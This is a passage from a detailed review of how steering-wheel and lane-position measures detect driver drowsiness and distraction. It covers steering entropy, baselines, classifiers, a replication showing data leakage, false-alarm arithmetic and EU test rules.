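| Size of error (degrees) | Baseline probability of each bin | Bits per error | Share of errors in baseline | Share of errors during a task |
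|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | 0.30 | 1.7 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.14 | 2.8 | 28% | 28% |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.05 | 4.3 | 10% | 13% |
| 1.2 to 1.6 | 0.01 | 6.6 | 2% | 6% |
| Over 1.6 | 0.001 (minimum) | 10.0 | 0% | 3% |

Each row except the last covers two bins, one for errors to the left and one for errors to the right. The 1.4-degree error from the example above falls in the fourth row and scores 6.6 bits. The average is 2.4 bits for driving that matches the baseline and 2.9 bits during the task. Nearly all of the increase comes from a few large errors, which the method is designed to detect. But a minute of driving at four readings a second yields about 240 errors, so one extra 10-bit error raises the average by only about 0.03 bits.

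The 2005 formula uses the logarithm of the baseline probability, which the 1999 method did not. The 1999 method used the baseline to set the bins, then measured how widely the new drive's errors were spread among them, regardless of how common each bin had been in the baseline. A driver whose errors all fell into one rare bin would have scored zero, because errors in a single bin have no spread. With the 2005 formula, this driver would score at least 6.6 bits.

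Boer and colleagues also replaced the fixed forecast with an autoregressive filter, which is a forecast fitted to the individual driver. The error becomes

e(n) = s(n) + a₁ s(n−1) + a₂ s(n−2) + a₃ s(n−3)

where the three weights are those that best predict the first 60 seconds of that person's baseline. (The 1999 formula is the case where they equal −2.5, 2 and −0.5.) The next 60 seconds provide the baseline entropy, so that the analyst doesn't score the same data that set the weights. The fixed formula has trouble with slow movements. Over three readings a slow turn of the wheel looks almost like a straight line, so the forecast is nearly right and the error tiny, even if the driver wouldn't normally steer that way. The fitted filter keeps more of these slow changes, including the long manoeuvre that often follows a quick correction.

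The revised method also filters out the fastest movements and then takes four readings a second, where the original took seven. Four readings a second can represent movements of up to 2 Hz, which Boer and colleagues consider the natural range of human steering. At higher rates, the result depends too much on noise. Boer and colleagues also raised alpha from 0.05 to 0.2. With the old value, 90 per cent of baseline errors fall into the two middle bins, so the method is barely sensitive to changes among ordinary errors. The number of bins mattered less. Anything from 12 to 32 gave the same results, but 10 or fewer made the measure less sensitive.

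Boer and colleagues chose these settings because they best separated distracted from undistracted driving in 12 people, and acknowledge that another data set might favour different ones. Other researchers haven't used the method much. Crisler and Storf (2012), in *A Decade of Steering Entropy*, attribute this partly to the complicated calculation and the lack of software, and they found little guidance on how to interpret the results.

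High steering entropy means that someone is steering less predictably than they did during their own baseline, but it doesn't identify the cause. Because the bins and the forecast come from each driver's own data, two drivers who both score 2.9 bits may be steering differently.

### How the road changes the values

A driver can be equally attentive on two roads and still produce very different numbers. Kountouriotis, Spyridakos and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying cognitive distraction using steering wheel reversal rates*, had 16 people drive a simulator on straight sections and on gentle bends with a radius of 750 metres. The drivers did the same mix of tasks on both, including plain driving. These are the averages:

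| Measure | Straight road | Bends |
|---|---|---|
| SDLP (metres) | 0.127 | 0.200 |
| Reversals of at least 0.5 degrees, per minute | 25.8 | 40.2 |
| Reversals of at least 2.5 degrees, per minute | 1.1 | 11.6 |

The larger reversals became more than ten times as common in the bends because the road required them. A detector that used this count, with a threshold set on straight roads, would give a false alarm at almost every series of bends. Steering entropy did not differ significantly between the two roads. Sixteen drivers are too few to rule out a difference, but the result is encouraging for a measure that compares each person with their own baseline.

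Speed affects these measures because a car responds more strongly to the wheel when it goes faster. In the simplest model of a car, the sideways acceleration from a given wheel angle grows with the square of speed, so one degree at 130 km/h has the same effect as 2.6 degrees at 80 km/h. The difference is smaller in most real cars, which turn less sharply at speed than this model predicts. A driver who keeps the lane equally well at both speeds will therefore make smaller wheel movements at the higher speed, and fewer of them will reach a fixed threshold of 0.5 or 3 degrees.

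SDLP also varies with speed. *How standard deviation of lane position is affected by driving environment* (Brown, Milavetz and colleagues, 2026) pooled 38 simulator studies with 1,719 participants. In its statistical model, SDLP rises with the speed limit. It is also higher when there is other traffic and when the road has only one lane in the driver's direction, although drivers cross the lines less often in both cases. Age and equipment also affect SDLP. The same driving would give an SDLP about 2 centimetres higher in the study's large moving simulator than in its small fixed one.

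Wind and rough surfaces also make alert drivers correct their steering more, so Friedrichs and Yang estimate these disturbances from the car's own sensors. They calculate how much sideways acceleration the wheel angle should produce at the current speed and compare it with the measured value. A large difference suggests a crosswind or a sloping road. The sensors that count wheel rotations help detect bumps.

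Their system stops scoring the driver during strong disturbances, in bends, during lane changes and while the driver is accelerating or braking. It works only between 80 and 180 km/h. These limits prevent false alarms, but the system can't detect a driver who dozes off on a winding road at 70 km/h.

Another approach is to subtract the effect of the road. *Driver Drowsiness Detection Based on Steering Wheel Data* (Arefnezhad, Samiee and colleagues, 2019) divides the recording into three-second pieces and subtracts each piece's average wheel angle. If a driver holds the wheel at 10 degrees through a long bend and makes corrections of 1 degree around that angle, only the corrections remain. This works less well at the start of a bend, because the driver is still turning the wheel and part of that turn remains after the subtraction.

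### Why each driver needs a baseline

Even on the same road, people differ in how they steer. Friedrichs and Yang observed that some drivers make many corrections to hold their line, while others let the car wander before correcting it. These differences can be larger than the effect of drowsiness.

Suppose one driver normally makes 40 small steering corrections a minute and another makes 20. If the first driver drops to 20, something has probably changed. A detector that flags any count below 25 would miss the decline until the count passed that limit, and it would classify the second driver as drowsy from the start of the drive. Dividing each driver's current count by their own starting count gives 0.5 for the first and 1.0 for the second, which is a more useful comparison.

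Friedrichs and Yang assume that people are awake when they start driving, so they divide most of their measures by a baseline, which is the highest value from the early part of the drive. They got the best results when this period lasted up to 40 minutes. A longer period makes the baseline more reliable but delays the first assessment of the driver. If a driver is already sleepy at the start, perhaps after a night shift, continued sleepiness will look normal compared with the baseline.

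A baseline can't correct for everything that happens later, either. A driver who leaves a windy coast road for a sheltered motorway may make fewer corrections just because there is less wind. Friedrichs and Yang also saw many wide-awake drivers steer carelessly when the motorway was empty or when they were talking. They concluded that drowsy drivers behaved the same way and that their measures could not distinguish the two.

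### Combining the measures

A classifier is an algorithm that uses several measures from the same stretch of driving to sort that stretch into a category such as "drowsy" or "alert". Combining measures can help distinguish between causes, because two causes may have the same effect on one measure but different effects on another.

In the simplest kind, each measure has a weight. As a made-up example, suppose that all values are relative to the driver's baseline, and the classifier calculates

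score = 2 × (1 − small corrections) + (SDLP − 1) + (large corrections − 1)

and warns when the score exceeds 1.5. A drowsy driver makes 0.6 times the usual number of small corrections, has 1.5 times the usual SDLP and makes 1.4 times as many large corrections. The score is 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.7, and the driver gets a warning. An alert driver in a crosswind might have the same SDLP and the same number of large corrections, but 1.3 times as many small ones. The score is then −0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.3, and there is no warning.

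Real classifiers usually have more inputs and more complicated rules. Arefnezhad and colleagues calculate 36 features for each three-second window of steering, with a new window starting every 1.5 seconds. The features include averages, spreads and measures of how quickly the wheel moves back and forth. After discarding most of the features, they use a support vector machine, which treats each window as a point in a space with one dimension per feature and finds the boundary that best divides the drowsy points from the alert ones. Daza and colleagues use a neural network, which combines its inputs through layers of simple calculations, so it can learn that a measure matters only in combination with another.

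Some researchers add wavelet features. A wavelet is a short wave-shaped pattern. The analyst chooses its shape and a range of lengths, then slides it along the steering signal at each length and records how well it matches at each moment. Short versions match quick jerks and long versions match slow drifts, so the result shows how fast the movements were and when they happened. The energy at each length becomes another input for the classifier.

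The length of the window involves a compromise. A three-second window can register a change almost at once, but it rarely contains the events that matter. At 1.1 large reversals a minute, as on Kountouriotis's straight road, only about one such window in 18 would contain one. Daza and colleagues use 30 seconds. Friedrichs and Yang use a running average in which older values gradually lose weight:

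new average = λ × old average + (1 − λ) × latest value

With λ at 0.99, the latest value counts for 1 per cent. A higher λ gives a steadier result that takes longer to react.

Friedrichs and Yang also ran an algorithm 30 times to choose the most useful combination of measures from their long list. One measure of lane position had no correlation with the drivers' sleepiness ratings, but the algorithm selected it every time, presumably because it helped to interpret the others. The algorithm also selected the time of day and the time spent driving in every run. Both predict drowsiness well, but they would be the same for any driver on the same trip, and Friedrichs and Yang warn that they don't reflect the driver's actual condition.

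A classifier learns its weights or boundaries from examples that someone has already labelled as drowsy or alert, and these labels are much coarser than the steering data. Daza and colleagues collected a rating every five minutes, had three experts review it, and applied it to all ten of the 30-second windows in that period. If a driver struggled to stay awake for one minute and steered normally for the other four, a "drowsy" rating would mislabel eight windows of normal steering, and the classifier would learn from those errors.

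## How well do steering measures detect drowsiness?

Most published studies report that steering and other vehicle signals reveal drowsiness well. *Comparison of Lightweight Methods for Vehicle Dynamics-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection* (Nakagama, Ishii and Yoshizoe, 2025) lists 14 earlier studies with scores from 74 to 98 per cent. Three of those studies were about distraction. The rest differ in who drove, where they drove and how the researchers decided who was drowsy, so the scores can't be used to rank them. Nakagama and colleagues rebuilt three of the high-scoring methods and tested them on data not used to train them, and none came close to its published score.

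### What the main studies reported

Krajewski and colleagues kept 12 people in a laboratory from 1 a.m. to 8 a.m. and had them drive a simulated motorway in the dark, 40 minutes at a time. Every four minutes the driver and two observers each rated the driver's sleepiness on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), and the researchers averaged the three ratings. Their classifier sorted four-minute segments of steering data into "strong fatigue" (8 or more) and everything else (7 or less). It classified 86.1 per cent correctly, with a sensitivity of 77.4 per cent and a specificity of 93.3 per cent.

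The researchers removed every piece with an average rating between 7 and 8, so the data contained no borderline cases. They also tested the classifier on new recordings from the same 12 people, which doesn't show how well it would work on anyone else. The classifier used 1,251 features, but the 88 simplest ones scored 87.3 per cent on their own.

Arefnezhad and colleagues reported the 98 per cent figure. Their 39 bus drivers drove a bus simulator from about 2 p.m. until they were too drowsy to continue, for a total of about 53 hours. The researchers kept only the drives in which the drowsiness ratings covered the whole scale from 1 to 9, which left 20 hours and 36 minutes. This excluded drivers who never reached level 9, "fighting sleep". The researchers also removed all readings at level 7 to separate the two classes better.

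Nakagama and colleagues list lower figures for two well-known studies. McDonald and colleagues (2014) used steering angle to detect lane departures caused by drowsiness and reached 79 per cent, measured against observers' ratings. They used a random forest, which trains many decision trees on random parts of the data and combines their votes. Li and colleagues (2017) reached 78 per cent in real driving. Their method, as Arefnezhad and colleagues explain, scores how irregular the steering is, simplifies the scores into a series of straight lines, and compares the shape of that series with others.

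Friedrichs and Yang also studied driving on real roads. Their 54 drivers rated their own sleepiness every 15 minutes, and the researchers sorted the ratings into awake (below 6), questionable (6 to below 8) and drowsy (8 or more). A neural network using steering, lane and time-of-day measures classified 83.4 per cent of the test data correctly. Of its drowsy classifications, 54.6 per cent were correct. The other 45.4 per cent all involved drivers in the questionable class, who had some signs of sleepiness. These last two percentages don't measure how much of the drowsy driving the network detected.

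Hassan Ananda Kumar (2025), in *Steering behavior-based fatigue detection*, a master's thesis written with Volvo, analysed 44 truck drives by 27 drivers on a five-kilometre oval test track. The drives, from 2022, followed the EU test method, except that drivers rated their own drowsiness every 10 minutes instead of every five. A detector that learned each driver's normal steering caught 76 or 65 per cent of the drowsiness, depending on how cautiously it was set.

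| Study | Drivers and setting | Reference standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | 12 people, simulator, overnight | Average of one self-rating and two observers' ratings | 86% accuracy, 77% sensitivity, 93% specificity |
| Friedrichs and Yang | 54 people, 204 drives on real roads | Self-ratings every 15 minutes | 83% accuracy with three classes |
| Arefnezhad and colleagues | 39 bus drivers, simulator, afternoon | Self-ratings | 98% accuracy |
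| Hassan Ananda Kumar | 27 truck drivers, test track | Self-ratings every 10 minutes | 65% or 76% sensitivity |

### From the simulator to the road

The difference between simulators and roads is clearer in single measures than in these overall scores. A correlation of 0 means a measure has no linear relationship with the sleepiness ratings, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. In Krajewski and colleagues' simulator, the best steering features had a correlation of 0.59 with the ratings. In Friedrichs and Yang's road data, the strongest of the steering measures their algorithm often selected had correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.36, ignoring the sign. The rate of pauses followed by sudden corrections, the pattern Attention Assist is based on, had a correlation of about 0.16.

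Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in ratings that a measure accounts for. That share is about 35 per cent for the best simulator feature, 9 to 13 per cent for the best road measures and under 3 per cent for the pauses. A measure based on the time of day had a correlation of about 0.5, which gives a share of about 25 per cent, so it predicted how sleepy these drivers felt better than the road measures or the pauses did.

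Part of this gap may come from selection, because some of 1,251 features calculated for 12 people will correlate well by luck. Friedrichs and Yang also give good reasons to expect a real difference. On a public road, a supervisor or the driver has to end the drive when sleepiness becomes dangerous, so the clearest symptoms rarely get into the data. In a simulator, people can carry on until they are barely awake. Road drives also vary more in route, traffic, lane markings and vehicle. Even on real roads, drivers steered more calmly when a supervisor sat next to them.

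Removing the middle ratings makes a laboratory test easier in a similar way. On a long journey, a driver passes gradually from "alert" to "fighting sleep", and a warning would be most useful in between. Friedrichs and Yang kept this middle stretch as a separate class, and nearly half of the cases the network classified as "drowsy" belonged to it.

*Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025), a review for Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, rates the accuracy of drowsiness detection as low for vehicle-based measures and high for cameras and sensors on the body, based on an earlier review of the research. Deans and colleagues also found no industry standards for validating such systems in real use, so a fleet manager has no common test result for comparing two products.

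### The 2025 replication

Nakagama and colleagues suspected that some published scores were too good, partly because researchers rarely release their data or code. They wrote their own versions of three methods, ran them on a public dataset and published the code.

The dataset, collected by Aygun and colleagues, covers 82 people with an average age of 20. They drove a simulator along a straight four-lane highway, keeping to the right-hand lane and a limit of 65 mph. Each drive covered 37.4 kilometres and took about 25 minutes. The drivers had to brake at certain moments and answer spoken questions. In some drives, a small motor on their shoulder also vibrated every 6 to 10 seconds, and they pressed a button each time.

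Nakagama and colleagues judged drowsiness from EEG recordings, without any ratings of the drivers' sleepiness. They divided the strength of the slower brain waves (4 to 13 Hz) by that of the faster ones (13 to 20 Hz). A high ratio suggests drowsiness. They labelled the top 22.2 per cent of values "drowsy" and the bottom 60 per cent "awake". The 22.2 per cent presumably corresponds to the two sleepiest of the nine levels on the KSS (2/9).

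Under this rule, 22.2 per cent of the values count as drowsy however awake the drivers were. A group of 20-year-olds on a 25-minute drive with regular interruptions may not have been very sleepy. If so, the detectors had to tell alert driving from slightly less alert driving, which is much harder than detecting drowsiness in Arefnezhad's bus drivers.

The researchers tested each method twice, once following its original paper's procedure as closely as they could and once using the same procedure for all methods. The shared procedure used 80 per cent of the data for training, 10 per cent for adjusting the settings and 10 per cent for the final test.

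| Method | Published accuracy | Accuracy with a procedure like the original | Accuracy on separate test data | AUC on separate test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arefnezhad and colleagues | 98% | 97% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Zhao and colleagues (2009) | 95% | 57% | 49–51% | 0.49 |
| Wang and colleagues (2022) | 91% | 76% | 70% | 0.52 |
| Nakagama and colleagues' random forest | – | – | 88% | 0.85 |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so all three rebuilt methods were close to guessing.

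For the first method, Nakagama and colleagues found no description of how Arefnezhad's team had divided the data. The published results covered about 85 per cent of all the samples, so Nakagama's team inferred that Arefnezhad's team had tested the classifier on its training data. (The readings dropped at level 7 might account for the other 15 per cent.) When Nakagama's team tested the method this way, it scored 97 per cent, compared with 65 per cent on separate data. This doesn't prove that the original result had the same cause, but it shows that a detector can score 97 per cent even when almost nothing it has learned carries over to new data.

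Zhao and colleagues' method breaks the steering signal into wavelets. Its published "correct rate" of 95 per cent seems to combine training and test data. Even with a similar procedure, Nakagama and colleagues reached only 57 per cent. They attributed the gap to differences in labels and evaluation, but they also doubted the original recordings because the signals did not look like those of a real vehicle.

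Wang and colleagues designed the third method to detect phone calls, not drowsiness. Nakagama and colleagues first tested whether it could detect when drivers were doing the button task. It flagged every such period and had an accuracy of 76 per cent, but only 76 per cent of its flags were correct and its AUC was 0.50. A program that always gave the same answer would get these results if that answer were right for 76 per cent of the data. With the EEG labels, the method caught only 5 per cent of the drowsy windows but still had an accuracy of 70 per cent, because drivers were awake in most windows. Albadawi, Takruri and Awad (2022), in *A Review of Recent Developments in Driver Drowsiness Detection Systems*, warn against relying on accuracy with such imbalanced data.

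Nakagama and colleagues' own detector, a random forest, did far better than the other three methods, with an AUC of 0.85. It had access to all the features those methods used and to six signals, including lane position and acceleration. The result is therefore evidence for vehicle signals as a group, and we can't tell how much steering contributed.

The researchers acknowledge that this gave the random forest an advantage, and that random forests usually work well with default settings, while the other methods need careful tuning and may not have had enough. A straight road at constant speed also requires little steering, which limited the information available to methods based only on steering. The researchers had also replaced the original self-ratings with EEG, a reference standard that often disagrees with how sleepy people feel. The drop from 98 to 65 per cent therefore combines the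 effect of proper testing with the effects of new drivers, a new road and new labels. But Nakagama and colleagues got both 97 and 65 per cent from the new data, so only the testing procedure can explain the difference between those two figures.

The figures in the final comparison also look inconsistent. The share of the test data that was drowsy can be calculated from a detector's accuracy, sensitivity and positive predictive value. The published values imply about 17 per cent for the random forest, 31 per cent for Wang's method and 50 per cent for the other two, although all four should have had the same test. For the last two, sensitivity equals accuracy, which happens automatically when software averages sensitivity over both classes, so the table may mix two definitions of sensitivity. The AUC is safer to compare because it doesn't depend on the share of drowsy data.

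### How data leakage inflates accuracy

Data leakage means that information from the test data reaches a detector during development. Testing on the training data is the crudest form. A flexible classifier can fit the quirks of each training recording, and so score highly even if those quirks are unrelated to drowsiness.

Overlapping windows cause a less obvious leak. Each of Arefnezhad and colleagues' three-second windows shares half its data with the next. If a program randomly assigns 80 per cent of such windows to training, the chance that at least one of a test window's two neighbours is in the training data is 1 − 0.2², or 96 per cent. Nearly every test window then shares at least half its data with the training set.

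Nakagama and colleagues used the same windows in their common test, and they don't say whether they kept each person's data together when they split it into training and test sets. If they didn't, their 88 per cent may be too high for the same reason. The other methods would have had the same advantage and still failed, but this is only weak evidence that the 88 per cent is sound, because random forests are good at memorising training data.

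Leakage can also happen when the same driver appears in both the training and test data. If one participant was drowsy for most of a session and another was alert throughout, a classifier can label most windows correctly by recognising each person's steering style, without detecting any change in either person. Friedrichs and Yang kept each drive whole, so no part of a test drive appeared in training. But 54 people made their 204 drives, so many test drives probably came from someone whose other drives were in the training data. A stricter test would use only drivers who are absent from the training data, because a system in a new car won't have been trained on its buyer.

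Finally, researchers can leak information through the settings they choose. Arefnezhad and colleagues tried several window lengths and kept the one that performed best. Hassan Ananda Kumar chose the size of steering reversal, the filter and the amount of smoothing that gave the highest correlation with the drivers' ratings, apparently on the same drives later used to test the detector. These choices are sensible, but a detector tends to score higher on the data used to make them than on new data.

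### How many alarms would be correct?

If we take the random forest's results at face value, 64 per cent of the windows it flagged were drowsy, and it flagged 70 per cent of all drowsy windows. Nakagama and colleagues don't report its specificity, but we can estimate it with simple arithmetic.

The detector's error rates imply that about 17 per cent of the windows are drowsy. If p is the share of drowsy windows, the detector misses 30 per cent of them, or 0.30p, and correctly flags the other 0.70p. Those correct flags are 64 per cent of all its flags, so the false flags are 0.70p × 36/64, or about 0.39p. Its errors therefore total about 0.69p. At 88 per cent accuracy, errors are 12 per cent of the windows, so p is 0.12/0.69, or about 0.17.

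About 17 per cent of the test windows were therefore drowsy, and a program that always answered "awake" would have scored about 83 per cent, five points below the 88 per cent. False flags made up about 7 per cent of all windows, or 8 per cent of the awake ones, so the specificity was about 92 per cent.

Most drivers are drowsy for much less than 17 per cent of the time. Nobody knows the exact figure, but if it were 2 per cent, the driver would be drowsy in 200 out of 10,000 windows, and the detector would flag 140 of them. It would also flag about 800 of the 9,800 windows in which the driver was alert, so only about 15 per cent of its alarms would be correct. The table shows the same calculation for other assumptions.

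| Share of driving time that is drowsy | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 17% (as in the test) | 64% |
| 10% | 49% |
| 5% | 31% |
| 2% | 15% |
| 1% | 8% |

Krajewski and colleagues' detector, with a sensitivity of 77 per cent and a specificity of 93 per cent, would do little better. If drivers were drowsy 2 per cent of the time, about 19 per cent of its alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct at that rate of drowsiness, a detector that catches 70 per cent of drowsy windows would need a specificity of about 98.6 per cent.

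These estimates are probably too optimistic, because they assume that a detector works as well on a real road as in a simulator. The replication's figures are also inconsistent. Its labelling rule, 22.2 per cent drowsy against 60 per cent awake, implies that 27 per cent of the labelled windows were drowsy, not the 17 per cent calculated here. If 27 per cent is right and the other two figures are correct, the accuracy should have been about 81 per cent, and only 9 per cent of alarms on the road would be correct.

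With a new window every 1.5 seconds, sounding an alarm for every flagged window would give an alert driver about 190 false alarms an hour, so a real system has to wait for more evidence. If errors were independent, requiring three flags in a row would cut false alarms from 8 per cent of alert windows to less than 0.1 per cent. But neighbouring windows share data, and a crosswind or a stretch of rough road can last for minutes, so false flags come in clusters and the reduction would be smaller. Requiring three flags also lowers sensitivity.

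A single needless drowsiness warning is harmless, but a driver who has seen several may ignore the next one or turn the warnings off, which EU law allows until the next time the car starts. False alarms can therefore be dangerous, although Arefnezhad and colleagues argue that they don't put the driver in danger, while a missed drowsy period can. Albadawi and colleagues likewise call high sensitivity essential.

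### Differences between drivers

Hassan Ananda Kumar's thesis compares a detector that uses the same rule for everyone with one that adapts to each driver. Both count steering reversals of less than 3 degrees and those of more than 6 degrees. As drivers got sleepier, the small reversals generally became rarer and the large ones more common.

The version with one rule for everyone used the two counts to classify each reading as drowsy or not. It caught 82 per cent of the drowsy readings but also flagged 65 per cent of the readings that were not drowsy, and its overall accuracy was 71 per cent. It follows that about 77 per cent of the readings were drowsy, so a program that always answered "drowsy" would have been more accurate. Two variants of the rule did no better on this comparison.

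The adaptive version spends up to 30 minutes measuring how much a driver's counts normally change. It then registers a trigger when the count of small reversals falls and the count of large ones rises by an unusual amount for that driver. It ignores very abrupt changes, which probably have another cause. When it required at least two triggers in five minutes, its sensitivity was 76 per cent and it gave false positives in 5 of 27 alert cases. Requiring three triggers reduced sensitivity to 65 per cent and false positives to 2 of 27.

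This is a large improvement, though adapting to the driver may not explain all of it. The adaptive version also uses changes over time and waits for several triggers before it raises an alarm. In addition, the thesis counts the adaptive version's false positives per case instead of per reading, so a case with an alert driver counts the same whether it has one false alarm in an hour and a half or ten.

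Drivers also show different signs of drowsiness. In the truck data, the size of steering reversal that best matched the sleepiness ratings differed for each driver. The best compromise, 6 degrees, gave an average correlation of 0.42 after heavy smoothing of both the steering and the ratings. Friedrichs and Yang found that quick steering corrections became more frequent with sleepiness in most drives, but not all. A personal baseline corrects for how much someone normally steers, but it works only if drowsiness changes their steering in the expected direction.

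The same person may also show the signs one night and not another. Krajewski and colleagues suggest that a tired driver who is tense or struggling to stay awake may not produce the typical pattern. A detector most needs to catch people at level 8 on the KSS, but they are by definition making an effort to stay awake, and that effort might hide the symptoms.

### How long a warning takes

Even when a study classifies drives correctly, its results may not show whether a warning would have come in time. Krajewski and colleagues needed four minutes of steering data for each decision. Nakagama's three-second windows are much faster, but they produce so many false alarms that a usable system would have to combine many windows.

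The adaptive truck detector has several delays. It can't warn while it is learning, which takes up to half an hour. It then calculates changes over a 20-minute window. According to Hassan Ananda Kumar, the warning comes five minutes after its conditions are met, and a truck at 80 km/h covers almost seven kilometres in that time. The design also requires the truck to have been above 65 km/h for at least five minutes before and after the period in question.

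In Peiris's tracking experiment, which was designed to make falling asleep easy, the first definite microsleeps came after 22 minutes on average. A driver would usually stay awake longer, but a detector that needs half an hour to learn someone's steering can't help a nurse who falls asleep 20 minutes into the drive home from a night shift.

These delays are acceptable in a system that recommends breaks on long drives, where sleepiness builds up gradually. But they make steering measures a poor way to detect the moment a driver falls asleep. A car can respond directly when it is about to leave its lane, whatever the driver's state.

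### What the EU rule requires, and what it leaves undetected

The European Commission's rule applies to cars, vans, buses and lorries that can go faster than 70 km/h. The drowsiness detection system must switch on automatically above 70 km/h, operate normally between 65 and 130 km/h, and work by day and night on divided roads with visible lane markings. The Commission recommends steering or lane position as the main input. Its examples of suitable signs of drowsiness are more weaving, and fewer small steering corrections combined with more large, fast ones.

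A system is supposed to warn drivers by level 8 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), but it can pass with an average sensitivity just above 40 per cent in a simulator, or 35 per cent on an open road. If ten people each became drowsy once, a system would pass by warning five of them in a simulator or four on an open road.

Because the 40 per cent is an average, it can hide large differences between people. A system that always worked for half of the participants and never for the other half would score 50 per cent. The Commission recognises this problem and also lets manufacturers pass by showing statistically that 95 per cent of drivers get a sensitivity above 20 per cent. It says manufacturers should prefer this option, but they may use either.

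The scoring leaves out a lot of driving. Once a system has given one correct warning, the rest of that test doesn't count, including any drowsy periods the system misses. Results from the learning phase, which can last up to 30 minutes, don't count either. The manufacturer includes only participants with at least one correct warning or one miss. This excludes anyone who stays alert for the whole drive, and those drivers would best reveal false alarms.

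The rule also allows a long delay. If a manufacturer uses a reference standard with readings more often than every five minutes, the system has ten minutes from the last reading below the threshold before a failure to warn counts as a miss. A car at 110 km/h travels about 18 kilometres in that time.

Manufacturers run these tests themselves on a road, on a track or in a simulator. If they use a simulator, they must document how it differs from real driving. The Commission recommends muting the warning during the test so that it doesn't wake the participant before the next rating. With the warning muted, the test can't show whether drivers respond to it.

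The approval body reviews the documents and may ask for the raw data. It must also run at least one test of its own, using a procedure that the manufacturer supplies. The system passes this check the first time it gives a warning. If it gives none, the testers may try up to two more times.

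## What do control inputs show about distraction and mind wandering?

A drowsy driver usually weaves more and makes fewer small steering corrections. A driver doing mental arithmetic often weaves less and makes more small corrections, so a detector built to catch drowsiness could rate that driver as unusually alert. When a driver looks away from the road, the car drifts and the driver then makes large corrections.

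Kountouriotis and colleagues compared these kinds of distraction in their simulator experiment with straight roads and gentle bends. Their 16 drivers did three tasks for 30 seconds at a time. In one, they counted backwards in sevens from a three-digit number. In the other two, they searched a grid of arrows for the one pointing up and called out its position. The grid appeared either on a screen low on the driver's left or on the back of a car 25 metres ahead.

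Counting backwards reduced weaving, measured as the standard deviation of lateral position (SDLP), and raised the number of steering reversals of at least 0.5 degrees. Searching the low screen raised the number of reversals of at least 2.5 degrees but hardly changed SDLP. The researchers had expected the search to increase weaving, as similar tasks had in earlier studies. They suggest the difference arose because their drivers answered aloud and had nothing to operate by hand.

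When the arrows were on the car ahead, SDLP fell about as much as it did during counting. The drivers were still searching a picture, but their eyes stayed near the middle of the road. Where drivers look seems to affect lane keeping more than whether the task is visual.

### A phone call that steering variance missed

A phone conversation is harder to detect from steering than a visual task. In the 2005 experiment by Boer and colleagues, 12 drivers followed a car for two minutes while its speed varied between 55 and 75 mph. They did this with no other task, during a hands-free phone call, and while doing common in-vehicle tasks that required them to look away. The table shows p-values comparing each task with plain driving. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the task had no effect.

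| Measure | Hands-free call | Visual tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Steering variance | 0.85 | 0.0005 |
| Bandwidth (how far steering extends into quick movements) | 0.62 | 0.005 |
| Steering entropy with the fixed forecast | 0.02 | 0.009 |
| Steering entropy with the forecast fitted to each driver | 0.009 | 0.0005 |

Variance and bandwidth clearly distinguished plain driving from the visual tasks but not from the call. Both versions of steering entropy, a score for how unpredictable someone's steering is, distinguished plain driving from the visual tasks and from the call.

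Boer and colleagues attribute the difference to variation in how drivers responded to the call. Some mainly made more slow steering movements, some mainly more quick ones, and others more of both. A measure of size alone misses drivers who steer more quickly but no further. Suppose a driver swings the wheel 1 degree to each side, first once every five seconds and then once every two and a half. The variance is 0.5 square degrees both times, but the wheel turns twice as fast the second time. The forecast errors used to calculate entropy grow with both the size and the speed of the movements.

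The result for the call is probably overstated, because the researchers tuned the method on these same recordings. Even with that tuning, entropy did not reliably separate the call from the visual tasks (p = 0.13), so a high score could mean that the driver was talking or looking at the radio. We also can't tell from a low p-value for the group how many individual calls a detector would catch.

A conversation can slow a driver's responses without showing in the steering. In *Behavioral Entropy as a Measure of Driving Performance*, Boer analysed the data from the original 1999 experiment, in which four drivers did 14 tasks on a winding simulated road. In some sessions they also pressed a button whenever a light came on. With no other task, they took 361 milliseconds to respond and had an average steering entropy of 0.471 on a scale of 0 to 1. Answering yes-or-no questions slowed their responses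 to 417 milliseconds, but their entropy was almost the same, at 0.469. Dialling a phone number by hand raised their response time to 506 milliseconds and their entropy to 0.679.

With only four drivers, the study could have missed a small rise in entropy. But the questions slowed responses by 15 per cent without making the steering any less predictable, so normal steering is poor evidence that a driver will notice other things in time.

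### Why a mental task can steady the car

Surprisingly, a distracted driver can hold the lane better. In *Effects of cognitive load on driving performance*, Engstrom, Markkula and Victor (2017) propose the cognitive control hypothesis, which holds that mental load impairs driving tasks that need deliberate control, such as unfamiliar or unpredictable ones, but leaves automatic skills unaffected.

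Lane keeping is largely automatic, which explains why a demanding task doesn't make it worse, but not why it would improve. Arousal is one possible cause, because a demanding task makes the brain more responsive in general, and the driver may then react to smaller steering errors.

Markkula and Engström (2017), in *Simulating effects of arousal on lane keeping*, tested whether differences in arousal could explain how both drowsy and mentally busy drivers steer. In an accumulation model of steering, they varied only k, the rate at which perceived error builds up towards a correction. With a low k, the simulated car weaved more, and its driver made fewer corrections overall but more corrections above 4 degrees. With a high k, the car weaved less and corrections below 1 degree became more common. Varying k alone therefore reproduced the typical steering of both groups. Markkula and Engström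 limit this claim to lane keeping, since drowsiness involves much more than low arousal. The simulations also show only that the explanation is possible, because the model had not yet been compared in detail with recordings of real drivers.

There are several rival explanations. According to the automatic steering hypothesis, paying attention to a well-practised skill disrupts it, so a distraction helps by drawing attention away. People doing mental tasks also tend to fix their eyes on the middle of the road, which may give them a better view of the lane or make them steer towards the point they are looking at. Drivers might also hold the wheel more stiffly, or protect their lane position at the expense of something else.

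Experiments with wind can help separate these explanations, because gusts make lane keeping less predictable and so less automatic. *Hierarchical control and driving* (2015) reports that a mental task improved lane keeping in still air and worsened it in gusts. The cognitive control hypothesis predicts this result, which also fits the automatic steering hypothesis. But in *Lane keeping under cognitive load*, drivers in a crosswind weaved less when they had a memory task, and their steering followed the strength of the wind more closely. A stiffer grip should have made their steering follow the wind less closely, so this result counts against that explanation and favours greater responsiveness.

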